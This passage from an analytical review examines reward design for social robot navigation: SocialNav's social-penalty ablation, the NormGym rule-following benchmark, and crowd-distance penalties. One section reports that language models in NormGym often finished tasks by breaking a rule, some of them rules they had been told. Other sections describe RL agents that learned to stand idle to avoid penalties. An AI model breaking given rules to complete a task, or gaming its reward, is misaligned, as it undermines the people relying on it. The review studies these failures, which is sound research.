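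*FLUX* (2026), which describes another navigation policy trained with a version of GRPO, at least states the principle behind its reward weights. The reward combines progress towards the goal with a penalty for entering people's personal space. The developers set the weights so that the worst social penalty is no larger than the typical progress reward, to stop the robot from prioritising avoidance over reaching its destination. With those two terms alone, a robot that makes typical progress never gets a negative total reward, however close it comes to someone.

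## SocialNav with the social reward switched off

Guo and colleagues retrained SocialNav's policy with the social term's weight set to zero. This ablation is more direct evidence of how much the term matters than the reward formulas are, because the weights in those formulas are unpublished. The retrained policy reached its goals about as often as the full model but travelled much farther on forbidden ground. It also complied less than the imitation policy that reinforcement learning (RL) had started from.

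### Nine unseen places

The SocNav Benchmark consists of nine places absent from the training data: three parks, three streets, two offices and a campus, covering 73,000 square metres in total. Guo and colleagues captured each place and rebuilt it with 3D Gaussian splatting, which renders a scene from many small, blurred blobs of colour. They also converted each scene to a solid surface so that the simulator, Isaac Sim, could detect collisions. The robot is a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged machine about the size of a dog. Every model uses the same walking controller, so differences in the scores come from the waypoints.

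In each place, the start and goal are 20 metres apart for ten trips and 100 metres apart for another ten, making 180 trips in total. Simulated pedestrians, at most six per 100 metres of path, walk their own routes at about 1 metre per second and don't make way for the robot.

The office trips barely test compliance, because all unobstructed indoor floor counts as permitted. They make up 40 of the 180 trips, so the compliance scores are probably higher than they would be on streets and in parks alone.

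### Compliance fell below its starting point

The table compares the imitation policy, RL without the social term, and RL with the full reward. The last two columns show DCR and SPL divided by the success rate (SR), which gives averages for successful trips only. All figures are percentages.

| Policy | SR | SPL | DCR | Compliance given success | Directness given success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
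| Imitation only | 84.4 | 79.4 | 78.2 | 92.7 | 94.1 |
| RL without the social term | 84.7 | 78.5 | 61.4 | 72.5 | 92.7 |
| Full RL | 86.1 | 77.4 | 82.5 | 95.8 | 89.9 |

In Guo and colleagues' ablation, RL without the social term made the robot less compliant than the imitation policy it started from. On successful trips, the share of distance travelled on forbidden ground rose from about 7 per cent to about 27 per cent. With the full reward, it fell to about 4 per cent. The drop in compliance is easy to miss because the ablation appears beside the full model, while the imitation policy's scores are in a different table.

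If the robot succeeds equally often indoors and outdoors, and its successful office trips are fully compliant, then its compliance on successful outdoor trips is about 90 per cent after imitation learning and 65 per cent after RL without the social reward.

Without the social term, the robot must have complied less on some trips that both policies completed, because any difference in which trips they completed cannot explain the whole fall in compliance. Summed over the 180 trips, compliance fell by the equivalent of 30 fully compliant trips. The policy without the social term failed on only about 28 trips, so those failures could account for a loss of at most 28, even if the imitation policy had completed all of those trips with perfect compliance.

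The time compliance rate (TCR) shows the same pattern, at 78.4 per cent for imitation, 62.1 without the social reward and 82.9 with it. These figures are close to the DCR figures, so the robot probably moved at similar speeds on permitted and forbidden ground.

### Whether the violations were shortcuts

Guo and colleagues conclude that without the social term, the robot tends to take shorter but socially risky shortcuts. The DCR figures clearly support "risky", but the evidence for "shorter" is weaker and depends on the comparison. The policy without the social term has an SPL of 78.5, which is higher than the full model's 77.4 but lower than the imitation policy's 79.4. RL without the social term therefore made the robot much less compliant than the imitation policy and, measured by SPL, no more direct.

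SPL could be missing real shortcuts, though, because it doesn't reflect them if the reference path stays on permitted ground. Route lengths would show whether the robot took any, but Guo and colleagues don't report them.

The SocialNav paper also includes no example routes for the policy without the social term. Its pictures of a robot crossing lawns, driveways and dry streambeds show CityWalker, an earlier model. DCR measures how much of a route is on permitted ground, but not whether leaving that ground shortened the route. A robot that follows a pavement 2 metres wide but travels 1.1 metres to one side of its centre line is on the grass or in the road the whole way. Its DCR is 0, but its route is just as long as the permitted one. Sideways drift like this would lower compliance and leave SPL about the same, which matches the table.

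The role of the efficiency term is equally uncertain, because no published run removes it. The caption of the ablation table describes switching off each reward term in turn, but the table contains only the run without the social term, and the conference version adds no others. Three terms remained in that run, and any of them could be responsible for the robot's behaviour. At equal weights, the expert term should even have kept the robot on the pavement at a corner.

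### Three other ways to lose compliance

Removing the social term made the other terms stronger if Guo and colleagues kept GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation, but they don't say whether they did. Suppose the social term has a standard deviation of 0.30 within a group, and the other terms together vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the total has a standard deviation of √(0.30² + 0.10²) = 0.32. A path that scores 0.10 above average on the other terms then gets an advantage of 0.32 from them. Without the social term, it gets 1.0, about three times as much.

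The training settings are then unchanged, but the remaining terms have much more influence on each update. This could make the policy drift farther from its starting point, but it doesn't explain why the drift led the robot onto forbidden ground, because the division strengthens the expert term as much as the efficiency term.

Forgetting is another possible cause, since a neural network trained further on a narrow task can lose abilities that the new training does not exercise. SocialNav's RL stage uses only the simulated city SocCity, which is much less varied than the data for its imitation stages. Guo and colleagues describe no penalty for moving away from the imitation policy and no rehearsal of earlier data in this stage. *ABot-N0* reports mixing about 20 per cent reasoning data into the second training phase to prevent forgetting, but doesn't mention doing so in the RL phase.

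General forgetting should also have made the robot worse at reaching its goals. But its success rate hardly changed, and its route completion, which gives partial credit for failed trips, rose from 88.1 to 90.3 per cent. If forgetting is the explanation, the robot must have forgotten where it may walk but remembered how to get to a destination. That is possible, since the remaining reward terms still trained it to make progress along expert paths.

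The third possibility is that the policy learned something that works in SocCity but fails elsewhere. For example, it might have learned to keep a fixed distance from the fronts of buildings, which would keep it on the pavement in a regular city but not in a park. The social term could offset such errors because it rewards the robot for keeping its distance from forbidden ground as well as for staying off it. In an unfamiliar place, a small mistake is less likely to take a robot off the path if it has learned to walk in the middle rather than near the edge.

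Guo and colleagues could test this by measuring compliance in a part of SocCity kept out of training. If compliance fell there too, poor transfer would not be the main cause.

The social term is important under all three explanations, because compliance did not fall when RL used the full reward in the same city and started from the same kind of policy. It is still unclear why training on the rest of the reward alone lowers compliance. If the efficiency term is responsible, a designer could reduce its weight, but if the robot forgets, changing that weight might do nothing and rehearsing old data would be better.

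### RL without the cognitive data

Guo and colleagues also varied the training data. Their "cognitive data" consists of the hand-drawn outlines of permitted ground, the written reasoning and the general questions about images. The table adds compliance given success to their results. The first four rows are imitation policies, each trained on one more kind of data than the last. Both RL policies were trained with the full reward.

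| Training | SR | DCR | Compliance given success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-robot paths | 65.0 | 58.0 | 89.2 |
| Video paths added | 76.7 | 62.9 | 82.0 |
| Simulated paths added | 82.2 | 69.8 | 84.9 |
| Cognitive data added | 84.4 | 78.2 | 92.7 |
| RL without cognitive data | 80.0 | 68.1 | 85.1 |
| RL with all data | 86.1 | 82.5 | 95.8 |

Without the cognitive data, RL lowered DCR from 69.8 to 68.1 because the robot completed 144 trips instead of 148, and each failed trip counts as zero in the average. Compliance on completed trips was 84.9 per cent before RL and 85.1 per cent after it. Guo and colleagues take the lower DCR as a sign that RL needs the social knowledge in those data and makes the robot less compliant without it, but the drop is not evidence that the robot behaved worse on the trips it completed.

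A weaker version of their conclusion may still be right. RL with the social term raised compliance given success by 3.1 points with the cognitive data and by only 0.2 points without it. This would make sense because RL leaves the vision-language model unchanged, so it can only improve choices between kinds of ground that the model already tells apart.

In this run, the policy went through RL in SocCity with the social term but without the cognitive data, and its compliance on successful trips stayed the same. Training in the simulated city therefore doesn't have to cause forgetting that reduces compliance in other places, at least when the reward includes the social term.

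Adding the video paths raised DCR by 4.9 points but lowered compliance given success from 89.2 to 82.0 per cent, so the higher DCR may not reflect better social behaviour. Compliance may have fallen because the people who filmed the videos crossed roads and lawns themselves, or because the more successful policy completed harder trips. If it behaved exactly as before on the 117 trips that the first policy completed, an average compliance of 42 per cent on its 21 additional successes would account for the fall.

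### How much could be chance

There are no published error bars, but we can roughly limit the sampling error because each trip's score lies between 0 and 1. Scores with mean m have a variance of at most m(1 − m). Using this maximum for 180 independent trips per policy gives the widest likely 95 per cent interval for each difference.

| Comparison | Difference | Widest interval |
|---|---|---|
| DCR, RL without the social term against imitation | −16.8 | ±9.3 |
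| DCR, full RL against RL without the social term | +21.1 | ±9.0 |
| DCR, full RL against imitation | +4.3 | ±8.2 |
| SPL, full RL against imitation | −2.0 | ±8.5 |

The two large differences are well outside the range of chance by this calculation. But if two trips in the same place have a correlation of 0.1, the intervals widen by a factor of √(1 + 19 × 0.1) = 1.7. The first interval becomes ±15.9, just under the difference of 16.8. A trip-by-trip comparison, however, would probably narrow the intervals considerably.

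The other two differences are much less certain. Guo and colleagues present the 4.3-point gain in DCR as the main benefit of their RL method and describe the 2-point fall in SPL as "a fundamental trade-off" between compliance and directness. Either difference could be due to chance. The success rates are even closer, at 84.4 and 86.1 per cent, or 152 and 155 trips out of 180.

Variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty. A 21-point difference between two single runs would be within the range of chance only if runs with the same reward had a standard deviation of at least 7.6 points. That would be a lot for a short final stage with very small updates, but it can't be ruled out, since one of the robots that Soualhi and colleagues trained had a 9-point standard deviation in success rate.

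The printed success rate without the social term, 84.7 per cent, is also odd because it doesn't match any whole number of successes out of 180. 152 successes would be 84.4 per cent, and 153 would be 85.0. Every other success rate that Guo and colleagues report on this benchmark does match a whole number. The figure could be the average of two rounds of testing, with 305 successes in 360 trips, or it could be a misprint. Either way, compliance given success would change by less than half a point.

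Guo and colleagues also did not test the policy without the social term in their real-world trials. They ran the full model on a real Go2, with 20 attempts each at a street crossing, an office park and a shopping mall, and it succeeded in 51 of 60. They reported only success rates for these trials.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A factorial experiment would provide the missing evidence by testing every combination of SocialNav's social and efficiency terms, each switched on or off, with the expert and smoothness terms always on. Results already exist for two of the four combinations. The table shows roughly what to expect from the other two under different explanations.

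| Social term | Efficiency term | DCR | If the efficiency term causes the loss | If forgetting or poor transfer causes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 82.5 | | |
| Off | On | 61.4 | | |
| On | Off | Not run | 82 or higher | About 82 |
| Off | Off | Not run | About 78 | About 61 |

The last row is the most important because it tests whether the efficiency term draws the robot across forbidden ground. If it does, removing both terms should leave compliance near the imitation policy's 78 per cent. If compliance still falls to about 61 per cent, the efficiency term is not the cause. A result halfway between would suggest that it is one of several causes.

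Removing a reward term also changes the scale of the others, so every run should divide the scores by the same fixed number instead of the group's standard deviation. A second set of runs using the usual standard deviation would show how much the rescaling matters.

All runs should start from the same imitation policy, and each combination needs several runs. If runs with the same reward vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, five runs per combination would give an interval of about ±7 points for the difference between two combinations, which is enough to tell 78 from 61. This would take 20 training runs, and the original RL stage used 16 GPUs per run.

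The researchers should test each policy in the nine benchmark places and in an unused part of SocCity, recording the length of every route and the metres travelled on each kind of ground. If compliance fell only in the benchmark places, that would indicate poor transfer. Route lengths would show whether the robot saved any distance by leaving the pavement, the most direct test of whether the violations were shortcuts. The researchers could also keep training on the earlier data in some runs without the social term, to separate forgetting from the other causes.

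### A later model with higher scores on both

*ABot-N0*, which Amap published in February 2026, reports results for a larger model on the same benchmark. The model's reward has the same four kinds of term, and its RL stage also uses SocCity.

| Model | SR | SPL | DCR | Compliance given success | Directness given success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialNav, full RL | 86.1 | 77.4 | 82.5 | 95.8 | 89.9 |
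| ABot-N0 | 88.3 | 79.2 | 85.1 | 96.4 | 89.7 |

ABot-N0 scores higher than SocialNav on both SPL and DCR, so SocialNav's scores aren't a fixed limit on how well a robot can combine the two. Compared with SocialNav's imitation policy, ABot-N0 has almost the same SPL (79.2 against 79.4) and a DCR 7 points higher.

However, ABot-N0 improves on the full SocialNav model almost entirely because it arrives more often, completing 159 trips to SocialNav's 155. On successful trips, its routes were no more direct and its compliance was only 0.6 points higher. SPL and DCR both score a failed trip as zero, so a model that fails less often tends to score higher on both, even if the trade-off between directness and compliance is the same on the trips it completes.

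A four-trip difference could also be chance. If it is real, it could have many causes. ABot-N0 has a different, larger language model, and its developers trained it on 16.9 million paths for five kinds of navigation task. They report no ablation of the reward, so its results cannot show what the social term contributed. They also leave SocialNav out of their table, which compares ABot-N0 only with CityWalker and three older models.

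Guo and colleagues' results give another reason to doubt a fixed trade-off. With the cognitive data, RL lowered directness given success from 94.1 to 89.9 per cent. Without those data, RL with the same reward raised it from 94.6 to 98.6 per cent, and compliance given success stayed about the same. If the social term always made routes longer, directness should have fallen in both cases. This is weak evidence because the sets of successful trips differ, but the effect of the reward seems to depend on the policy RL starts from.

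Particular trips can still involve a trade-off between taking a short route and staying out of prohibited areas. On the 40-by-30-metre lawn, for example, even a perfectly trained robot cannot stay off the grass and travel only 50 metres. A better model can avoid unnecessary detours and violations, but the benchmark scores combine those gains with the effects of any trade-off that the street layout makes unavoidable.

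### Tests since the original paper

Nobody appears to have repeated the ablation. *ABot-N1*, the successor to ABot-N0, reports a success rate of 92.9 per cent on outdoor trips, but it uses a new benchmark, so the figure cannot be compared with SocialNav's scores.

In *VbotNav-0*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their own model with several others, including SocialNav itself, which they did not retrain. They used 258 simulated trips in 145 scenes. All figures are percentages of trips, and a trip counts as a forbidden-ground failure if the model's predicted path ends on forbidden ground.

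| Model | Success | Forbidden-ground failure | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityWalker | 17.8 | 59.7 | 15.9 |
| SocialNav | 17.8 | 70.2 | 1.6 |
| VbotNav-0 | 55.0 | 38.8 | 3.5 |

SocialNav had far better compliance than CityWalker on SocialNav's own benchmark, but here the two succeeded equally often and SocialNav had more forbidden-ground failures. This is partly because CityWalker timed out on many trips, and a robot that gets stuck has fewer chances to choose a bad endpoint.

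The rule is also much stricter than DCR, because a single bad prediction can end the trip. If a trip requires 50 predictions and each has a 2.4 per cent chance of ending on forbidden ground, the robot would fail on 70 per cent of its trips. On the SocNav Benchmark, the same robot could correct its course after a bad prediction and lose only a few metres of compliant distance.

The test conditions may have put SocialNav at a disadvantage. Tan and colleagues collected the scenes themselves and probably trained their own model on similar ones. They had to convert their routes into target coordinates for SocialNav, and they do not state which version of SocialNav they used. Inaccurate targets could cause violations unrelated to shortcuts. *ABot-N1* describes how errors in maps and positioning can place the target itself in a traffic lane or a flower bed, so a robot that follows the coordinates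 exactly ends up there.

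## NormGym: a test in which the shortest path always breaks a rule

Guo and colleagues did not publish route lengths, so it is unclear how much distance SocialNav saved by leaving permitted ground. NormGym, a November 2026 benchmark, avoids this problem. Li and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University and the Vector Institute, built its test episodes so that taking the shortest path breaks a rule. They also trained small networks with and without penalties, then added a progress reward.

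### Fifty arbitrary rules

A NormGym world is a grid of 11 by 15 cells laid out as a café, a bank, a library or one of seven other public places. On each turn, an agent moves one cell or waits. A newcomer must complete two goals in order, usually reaching a spot and then leaving by a door. Scripted agents around it follow a rule that nobody tells the newcomer. When an agent breaks the rule, a red cross appears on the picture, so everyone can see the sanction.

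| Family | Rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue runs two steps right from the counter, then straight away from it |
| Allocation | 11 | At most one agent may stand in a marked zone |

The rules are deliberately arbitrary so that an agent has to learn them from the community rather than rely on what it already knows. But a model trained on many street scenes has probably picked up something about where people walk, so NormGym scores are a poor guide to how well it would behave around lawns.

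Li and colleagues place the entrance and the goals so that the direct route conflicts with the rule. If a rule forbids certain seats, for example, the newcomer enters next to them. If a rule limits how many agents may stand in a zone, scripted agents fill the zone and leave only once the newcomer reaches its edge. Every test episode therefore offers a shortcut, while many trips in an ordinary street test do not.

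A planner that ignored the rules finished every task, but its joint success, the share of episodes finished with no rule broken, was zero. This confirmed that the test works as designed. The result is not an estimate of how often such a planner would break a rule in an ordinary café, where many direct routes would be harmless.

### The forbidden bottom door

Li and colleagues test the rule against using the bottom door by telling the newcomer to sit at the bottom right, where that door is the nearest exit. Suppose the seat is three steps from the bottom door and seven from the right door, which the newcomer may use. These distances are made up, but NormGym's actual rewards are 10 points for each goal, −0.1 for each step, −5 for a collision and −20 for breaking the rule.

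The table gives the total reward from the seat onward, assuming no collisions and the discount factor of 0.99 used in training. An agent that stays put receives the step penalty forever.

| From the seat | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Leave by the bottom door | 9.5 | −10.1 |
| Leave by the right door | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Stay put | −10.0 | −10.0 |

Without penalties, the forbidden door scores 0.8 points higher, only because it saves four steps. With penalties, the permitted door scores far higher. A penalty of about 0.8 would make the two doors equal, and the actual penalty is about 25 times that.

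Li and colleagues set the penalty for breaking a rule at 20 points so that a shortcut could never make up for it. A test episode lasts at most 100 steps, so a shorter route can save at most 10 points in step penalties. An agent that maximises this reward therefore never chooses a forbidden route over a permitted one that reaches the same goals. In the lawn example, a penalty that far above the threshold would have kept the robot off the lawn, because the example assumed that training finds the best route.

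### Networks that finish and networks that wait

The trained agents are deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the total future reward of each available action and take the action with the highest estimate. Li and colleagues trained a separate DQN from scratch for each of the 50 rules, with one million steps in the café and no imitation stage. Each network's reward included the penalties, so training did not depend on inferring the rule from other agents' behaviour.

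The experiment compared two neural network designs. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) reads the map as one long list of numbers, while the convolutional network (CNN) first processes it with filters that preserve the arrangement of neighbouring cells. Each design ran three episodes per rule in the café and three in a place not used in its training, so every figure below is a percentage averaged over 150 episodes. Task success gives half credit for completing one of the two goals.

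| Network | Reward | Café, task | Café, joint | New places, task | New places, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | No penalties | 100.0 | 6.7 | 23.7 | 2.0 |
| MLP | Penalties | 10.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| MLP | Penalties and progress | 39.0 | 8.7 | 19.0 | 1.3 |
| CNN | No penalties | 98.3 | 8.7 | 34.3 | 4.0 |
| CNN | Penalties | 16.0 | 12.7 | 11.3 | 2.0 |
| CNN | Penalties and progress | 54.7 | 7.3 | 17.0 | 2.0 |

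Without penalties, the MLP networks finished every task in the café but broke the rule in 93 per cent of episodes.

Penalties almost eliminated task success but hardly changed joint success, which rose from 10 episodes to 12 for the MLP and from 13 to 19 for the CNN. Each design had one training run per rule, so differences that small could be chance. The comparison also can't separate the effects of the two penalties, because the runs without a penalty for breaking rules had no collision penalty either.

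But the joint figures obscure a large rise in compliance on finished tasks. With penalties, the MLP networks finished at most 16 tasks, 12 of them without violations, so compliance on finished tasks was at least 75 per cent, compared with 7 per cent without penalties. The networks did learn to avoid violations, but mostly by sacrificing task completion.

Those finished tasks probably had easy rules. All 12 of the MLP's joint successes and 16 of the CNN's 19 involved access rules, and neither design had any joint successes on procedure or coordination rules.

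Li and colleagues suggest that waiting may be a reason for the low task success. In the café, agents of both designs waited on about 55 per cent of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they waited the whole time. But in many other episodes the agent moved around and still did not finish, so waiting is probably not the whole explanation.

In new places, even the networks trained without penalties finished only a quarter to a third of the work. They had learned their way around one café, and their low joint success elsewhere is mostly because they failed to navigate.

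### Why waiting is easy to learn

Complying and finishing is the best policy under the penalised reward, so the problem must be in how the networks learn. In the door example, an agent that has tried only the bottom door has learned that leaving is worth −10.1 and staying put is worth −10.0, so it has no incentive to leave. The right door is worth 8.7, but the agent has to walk seven steps in another direction to learn this.

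Procedure rules penalize an untrained network more heavily. It picks among five actions at random, so in a 200-step training episode it tries to move on about 80 of the 100 forbidden turns. Some of those moves hit a wall, but each of the others loses 20 points. The total penalty can approach 1,600 points, while finishing a task earns 20. To do better than waiting, the network has to distinguish odd turns from even ones, using either a clock input that changes by half a per cent per step or the recent movements of other agents. But under a door rule, a random agent can move freely everywhere except through the forbidden door. This difference would explain why the joint successes are concentrated in the access family.

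A smaller penalty might work better. With a penalty of 2 points instead of 20, leaving by the bottom door would be worth 7.5, well above staying put but still below the 8.7 for the right door. The agent could first learn to finish and then learn which door to use. Li and colleagues tried only penalties of 0 and 20, so their results don't show whether a value in between would give both high task success and high compliance.

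*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same problem in a four-legged robot. The reward had many penalty terms, and the policy could learn to stand still because this avoided several of them at once. The developers multiplied the penalties by a factor that rose slowly from zero to one, so the robot learned to walk before the penalties had much effect.

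Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, trained a simulated mobile robot in two stages, first on the task reward alone and then, once its policy had largely settled, on the full reward. The full reward also covered speed, smoothness and staying near a planned path. Two-stage training had a larger advantage over training on the full reward throughout when these extra terms had more weight. Tests that reset parts of the system at the switch indicated that most of the benefit came from keeping the network trained in the first stage.

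Freitag and colleagues left out a collision penalty because in their tests it mainly hindered exploration and did not improve the final policy. This worked because a collision ended the episode, and with it any chance of earning the 100 points for arriving. Crossing a lawn does not end a trip, so a designer cannot leave out a lawn penalty in the same way.

Imitation can replace the first stage. SocialNav's policy could already navigate before reinforcement learning began, so it had little opportunity to learn to avoid penalties by standing still. NormGym's networks started without that ability, so their collapse is weak evidence about a robot that first learns from demonstrations. It is stronger evidence about how penalties affect an agent that cannot yet perform its task.

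### Paying for progress

The other common remedy for an agent that doesn't finish is a progress reward. In a second ablation, Li and colleagues kept both penalties, added 6 points for each move that shortened the path to the current goal, and subtracted 6 for each move that lengthened it. Task success in the café rose from 10.7 to 39.0 per cent for the MLP and from 16.0 to 54.7 per cent for the CNN. But joint success rose only from 12 episodes to 13 for the MLP, and fell from 19 to 11 for the CNN.

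How distance is measured may explain this. When the agent can choose its own door, the distance does not depend on which door the rule permits, since the agent could then infer the answer from it. Presumably it is the distance to the nearest door, permitted or not. If so, the agent in the example earns 6 points for each of the three steps to the bottom door, and the total of 18 almost offsets the 20-point penalty. On the way to the right door, it loses 6 points on each of the first two steps because they take it away from the nearest door, and it regains those points only later.

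Li and colleagues point out that their progress reward is not potential-based, so it can change which policy is best. The next table compares it with a potential-based version, whose potential is −6 points for each step of distance to the nearest door. Both penalties apply throughout.

| From the seat | No progress reward | Progress reward as used | Potential-based version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave by the bottom door | −10.1 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
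| Leave by the right door | 8.7 | 25.6 | 26.7 |
| Stay put | −10.0 | −10.0 | 8.0 |

The right door is best in every column, so in this example the missing discount factor does not change the best policy, but it does change the order of the two bad options. With the progress reward as used, breaking the rule is worth 17.7 points more than staying put, so an agent that has not discovered the right door will learn to leave by the wrong one. That would raise task success without raising joint success, as in the ablation.

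The potential-based version adds 18 points to all three options, so their ranking doesn't change. But it would give the seated agent 0.18 points per step for doing nothing, which is more than the step penalty of 0.1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar saw something similar in their three failed runs with the path distance, where episodes that timed out collected more undiscounted reward than episodes that reached the goal. They could not establish that this caused the failures, but it isn't clear that the potential-based version would have helped an agent that already waited too much.

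Measuring progress along permitted routes, as in the lawn example, would remove the reward for approaching a forbidden exit, but in NormGym it would also reveal the rule.

### Language models that do not know the rule

Li and colleagues designed NormGym mainly to test language models, which have to infer the rule. A model spends 200 turns in the café, where one of the other agents ignores the rule and is sanctioned for it. The model keeps a written guess at the rule and takes the final version into the test episodes. In the café, the best model, Claude Opus 5, had a task success rate of 95.7 per cent but a joint success rate of 55.3 per cent, so it often finished the task by breaking the rule.

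A model could commit this kind of violation because it has not identified the rule or because it does not follow it. To distinguish these causes, the researchers gave another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule in words. Its joint success rose from 44.0 to 90.7 per cent, so most of its earlier failures came from not identifying the rule.

In the remaining 14 of 150 episodes, the model almost always finished the task but broke a rule it had been given. These failures look more like slips than a preference for shortcuts. The model made no errors on access rules, where breaking the rule would simply give it a nearer door, a nearer seat or a more direct path. Its errors were on rules that require keeping track of turns, queues or other agents. The instructions also told it to comply, so the experiment does not test whether a model would break an unenforced rule to make a trip faster.

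Models learned mostly from their own violations. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol assumed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It dropped this assumption only after it was penalized itself, although other agents had already made 173 moves that contradicted it without being sanctioned. A street robot that learned this way would have to cross lawns to learn that it shouldn't, and most streets would have no signal like the test's red cross to show that it had broken a rule. Li and colleagues acknowledge that immediate, public sanctions and rules that never change make their world simpler than a real community.

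They also tried to teach a small language model the skill through reinforcement learning, then tested it on 17 rules kept out of training. Rewarding it for choosing the same moves as a planner with access to the rule raised task success from 23.5 to 43.1 per cent, but joint success only from 0 to 2.0 per cent (one of 51 episodes). When they also rewarded it for judging whether other agents' moves broke the rule, task success was about the same, at 44.1 per cent, but joint success reached 13.7 per cent (seven of 51 episodes).

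## Robots in crowds: raising the penalty, or replacing it with a limit

The forbidden door in NormGym stays in one place, but in a crowd, the space a robot should avoid surrounds each person and moves with them. The shortcut is often a narrow gap between two people. No map can mark that space in advance, so designers usually add a reward penalty for coming too close to people.

### What a second of intrusion costs

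Many benchmarks count intrusions using Edward Hall's zones from proxemics, the study of how much space people keep between themselves and others. These zones are averages, and individuals differ. *SINRL* (Tretter, Flögel and colleagues, 2025) gave each simulated person a personal radius between 0.3 and 0.7 metres, which the robot could not observe and had to infer from how the person moved. In a crossing crowd, the robot reached its goal on 99 per cent of trips, with 27 violations of those radii. An older robot, SARL, reached its goal on 98 per cent, with 203 violations.

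Most crowd rewards use one fixed distance for everybody. Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, publish a recent version with its constants. Their robot, JESSI, senses its surroundings with a laser scanner. Apart from a small penalty for turning fast, its reward has these parts:

| Event | Reward |
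|---|---|
| Arriving | +1 |
| Touching a person | −0.5 |
| Touching an obstacle | −0.05 |
| Gap g to the nearest person below 0.2 m | −(0.2 − g)/2 per second |
| Progress | +0.03 per metre closer to the goal |

A robot that spends one second 10 centimetres from a person loses 0.05 points. If it moves towards its goal at 1 metre per second, it also earns 0.03 points for progress, for a net loss of 0.02. At 14 centimetres the penalty and the reward cancel, and between 14 and 20 centimetres the robot gains points overall.

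That comparison overstates what the robot gains by intruding, because a robot that goes around the person earns the same progress reward later. Intruding only saves time, and since this reward has no time penalty, the value of that time depends on the discount factor. Suppose the factor is 0.99 per step of a quarter of a second, and the trip takes 18 seconds, about JESSI's average. Arriving two seconds later then reduces the value of arrival, measured at the start of the trip, from 0.485 to 0.448, a loss of 0.037. Spending one second 10 centimetres from the person halfway through the trip lowers the total by 0.034. That intrusion therefore raises the total reward if it saves two seconds, but lowers it if it saves only one.

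The robot receives no penalty in training for passing more than 20 centimetres from a person, although Hall's intimate zone extends to 45 centimetres. Van Der Meer and colleagues measure "space compliance" as the share of a trip spent more than 50 centimetres from everyone, so the robot can pass at 20 to 50 centimetres without penalty, which is most of the range they count as an intrusion.

### Raising the weight

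Soualhi and colleagues replaced the fixed distance with a cost that fades with distance. Each person has a cost field made of four bell curves, one for each of Hall's zones, with heights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 from the intimate zone outwards. With the published constants, one person's field is 0.62 at their own position, 0.42 at 0.45 metres, 0.22 at 1 metre and 0.05 at 2.6 metres. The training program adds up the fields of everyone within 5 metres, compresses the sum into the range from 0 to 1, and averages it over the robot's surroundings to get C. The social reward at each step is −15 times the change in C. The other reward terms are 1 point per metre of progress, +10 for arriving and −10 for a collision.

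The reward depends on the change in C, so it is almost potential-based shaping, and a robot that leaves someone's space gets back the points it lost on entering. The formula omits the discount factor, which leaves a lasting penalty of 0.15 × C per step when that factor is 0.99. By a rough calculation from the constants, one person right beside the robot adds about 0.06 to C, so the lasting penalty is about 0.009 points per step.

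The trained robots still changed a good deal. Soualhi and colleagues tested the reward on two existing navigation networks, AttnGraph and MultiSoc, among 15 simulated people. In the crossing scenario, people start on a circle and walk to the opposite side. The table compares a weight of 0 with a weight of 15.

| Scenario and network | Weight | Success | Path length | Trip time | Closest distance | Time within 0.45 m |
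|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, AttnGraph | 0 | 83% | 11.8 m | 11.5 s | 0.48 m | 11.1% |
| | 15 | 87% | 12.6 m | 12.0 s | 0.65 m | 6.6% |
| Crossing, MultiSoc | 0 | 88% | 10.9 m | 10.7 s | 0.48 m | 12.5% |
| | 15 | 89% | 11.9 m | 11.7 s | 0.58 m | 9.2% |
| Corridor, AttnGraph | 0 | 72% | 15.4 m | 13.4 s | 0.16 m | 10.9% |
| | 15 | 74% | 16.2 m | 14.4 s | 0.67 m | 5.5% |
| Corridor, MultiSoc | 0 | 60% | 14.6 m | 12.4 s | 0.19 m | 10.1% |
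| | 15 | 80% | 16.2 m | 14.5 s | 0.71 m | 8.2% |

At this weight, the robots kept farther from people and succeeded at least as often, but their paths were 6 to 11 per cent longer. In the corridor, some of that increase is probably an artefact, because the robots without the social term collided more and collisions cut trips short.

Multiplying the last column by the trip time gives a rough estimate of how long the robot spent within 0.45 metres of somebody. In the crossing scenario, AttnGraph took half a second longer on each trip and spent half a second less within that distance. MultiSoc took almost a second longer but reduced its time within that distance by less than 0.3 seconds.

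Soualhi and colleagues then varied the weight in the crossing scenario. As it rose, with both networks the robot kept a larger minimum distance, had a longer time to collision and spent less time in personal space. When the weight was too large, the success rate fell because the robot avoided narrow gaps it could have passed through. The researchers conclude that a larger weight makes motion safer but can make a robot inefficient in dense crowds, so a designer has to look for a value in between.

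It is an open question why a nearly neutral reward has such a clear effect. One possible reason is that a robot that collides never recovers the reward it lost on the approach, because the episode ends with −10 and no social reward. A larger weight makes that loss larger. The other possible reason is that a reward can change what a network learns in a limited number of steps even if it hardly changes the best policy.

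The shape of the field also mattered. People care about the direction from which a robot approaches, so Soualhi and colleagues tried a field that pointed along each person's direction of travel. With this field, AttnGraph spent 11.7 per cent of its time within 0.45 metres of someone, slightly more than with no social term, and MultiSoc spent 13.8 per cent. The researchers suggest that the field changes direction whenever a pedestrian turns, which makes the reward noisy and hard to learn from.

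### Freezing

The opposite fault is the freezing robot problem, in which a robot stops in a crowd and stays there. In its classical form, a planner predicts where each person will go, and its predictions become less certain the further ahead they go. In a dense crowd, the areas where people might be soon cover every path, so the planner treats every move as dangerous and stops the robot.

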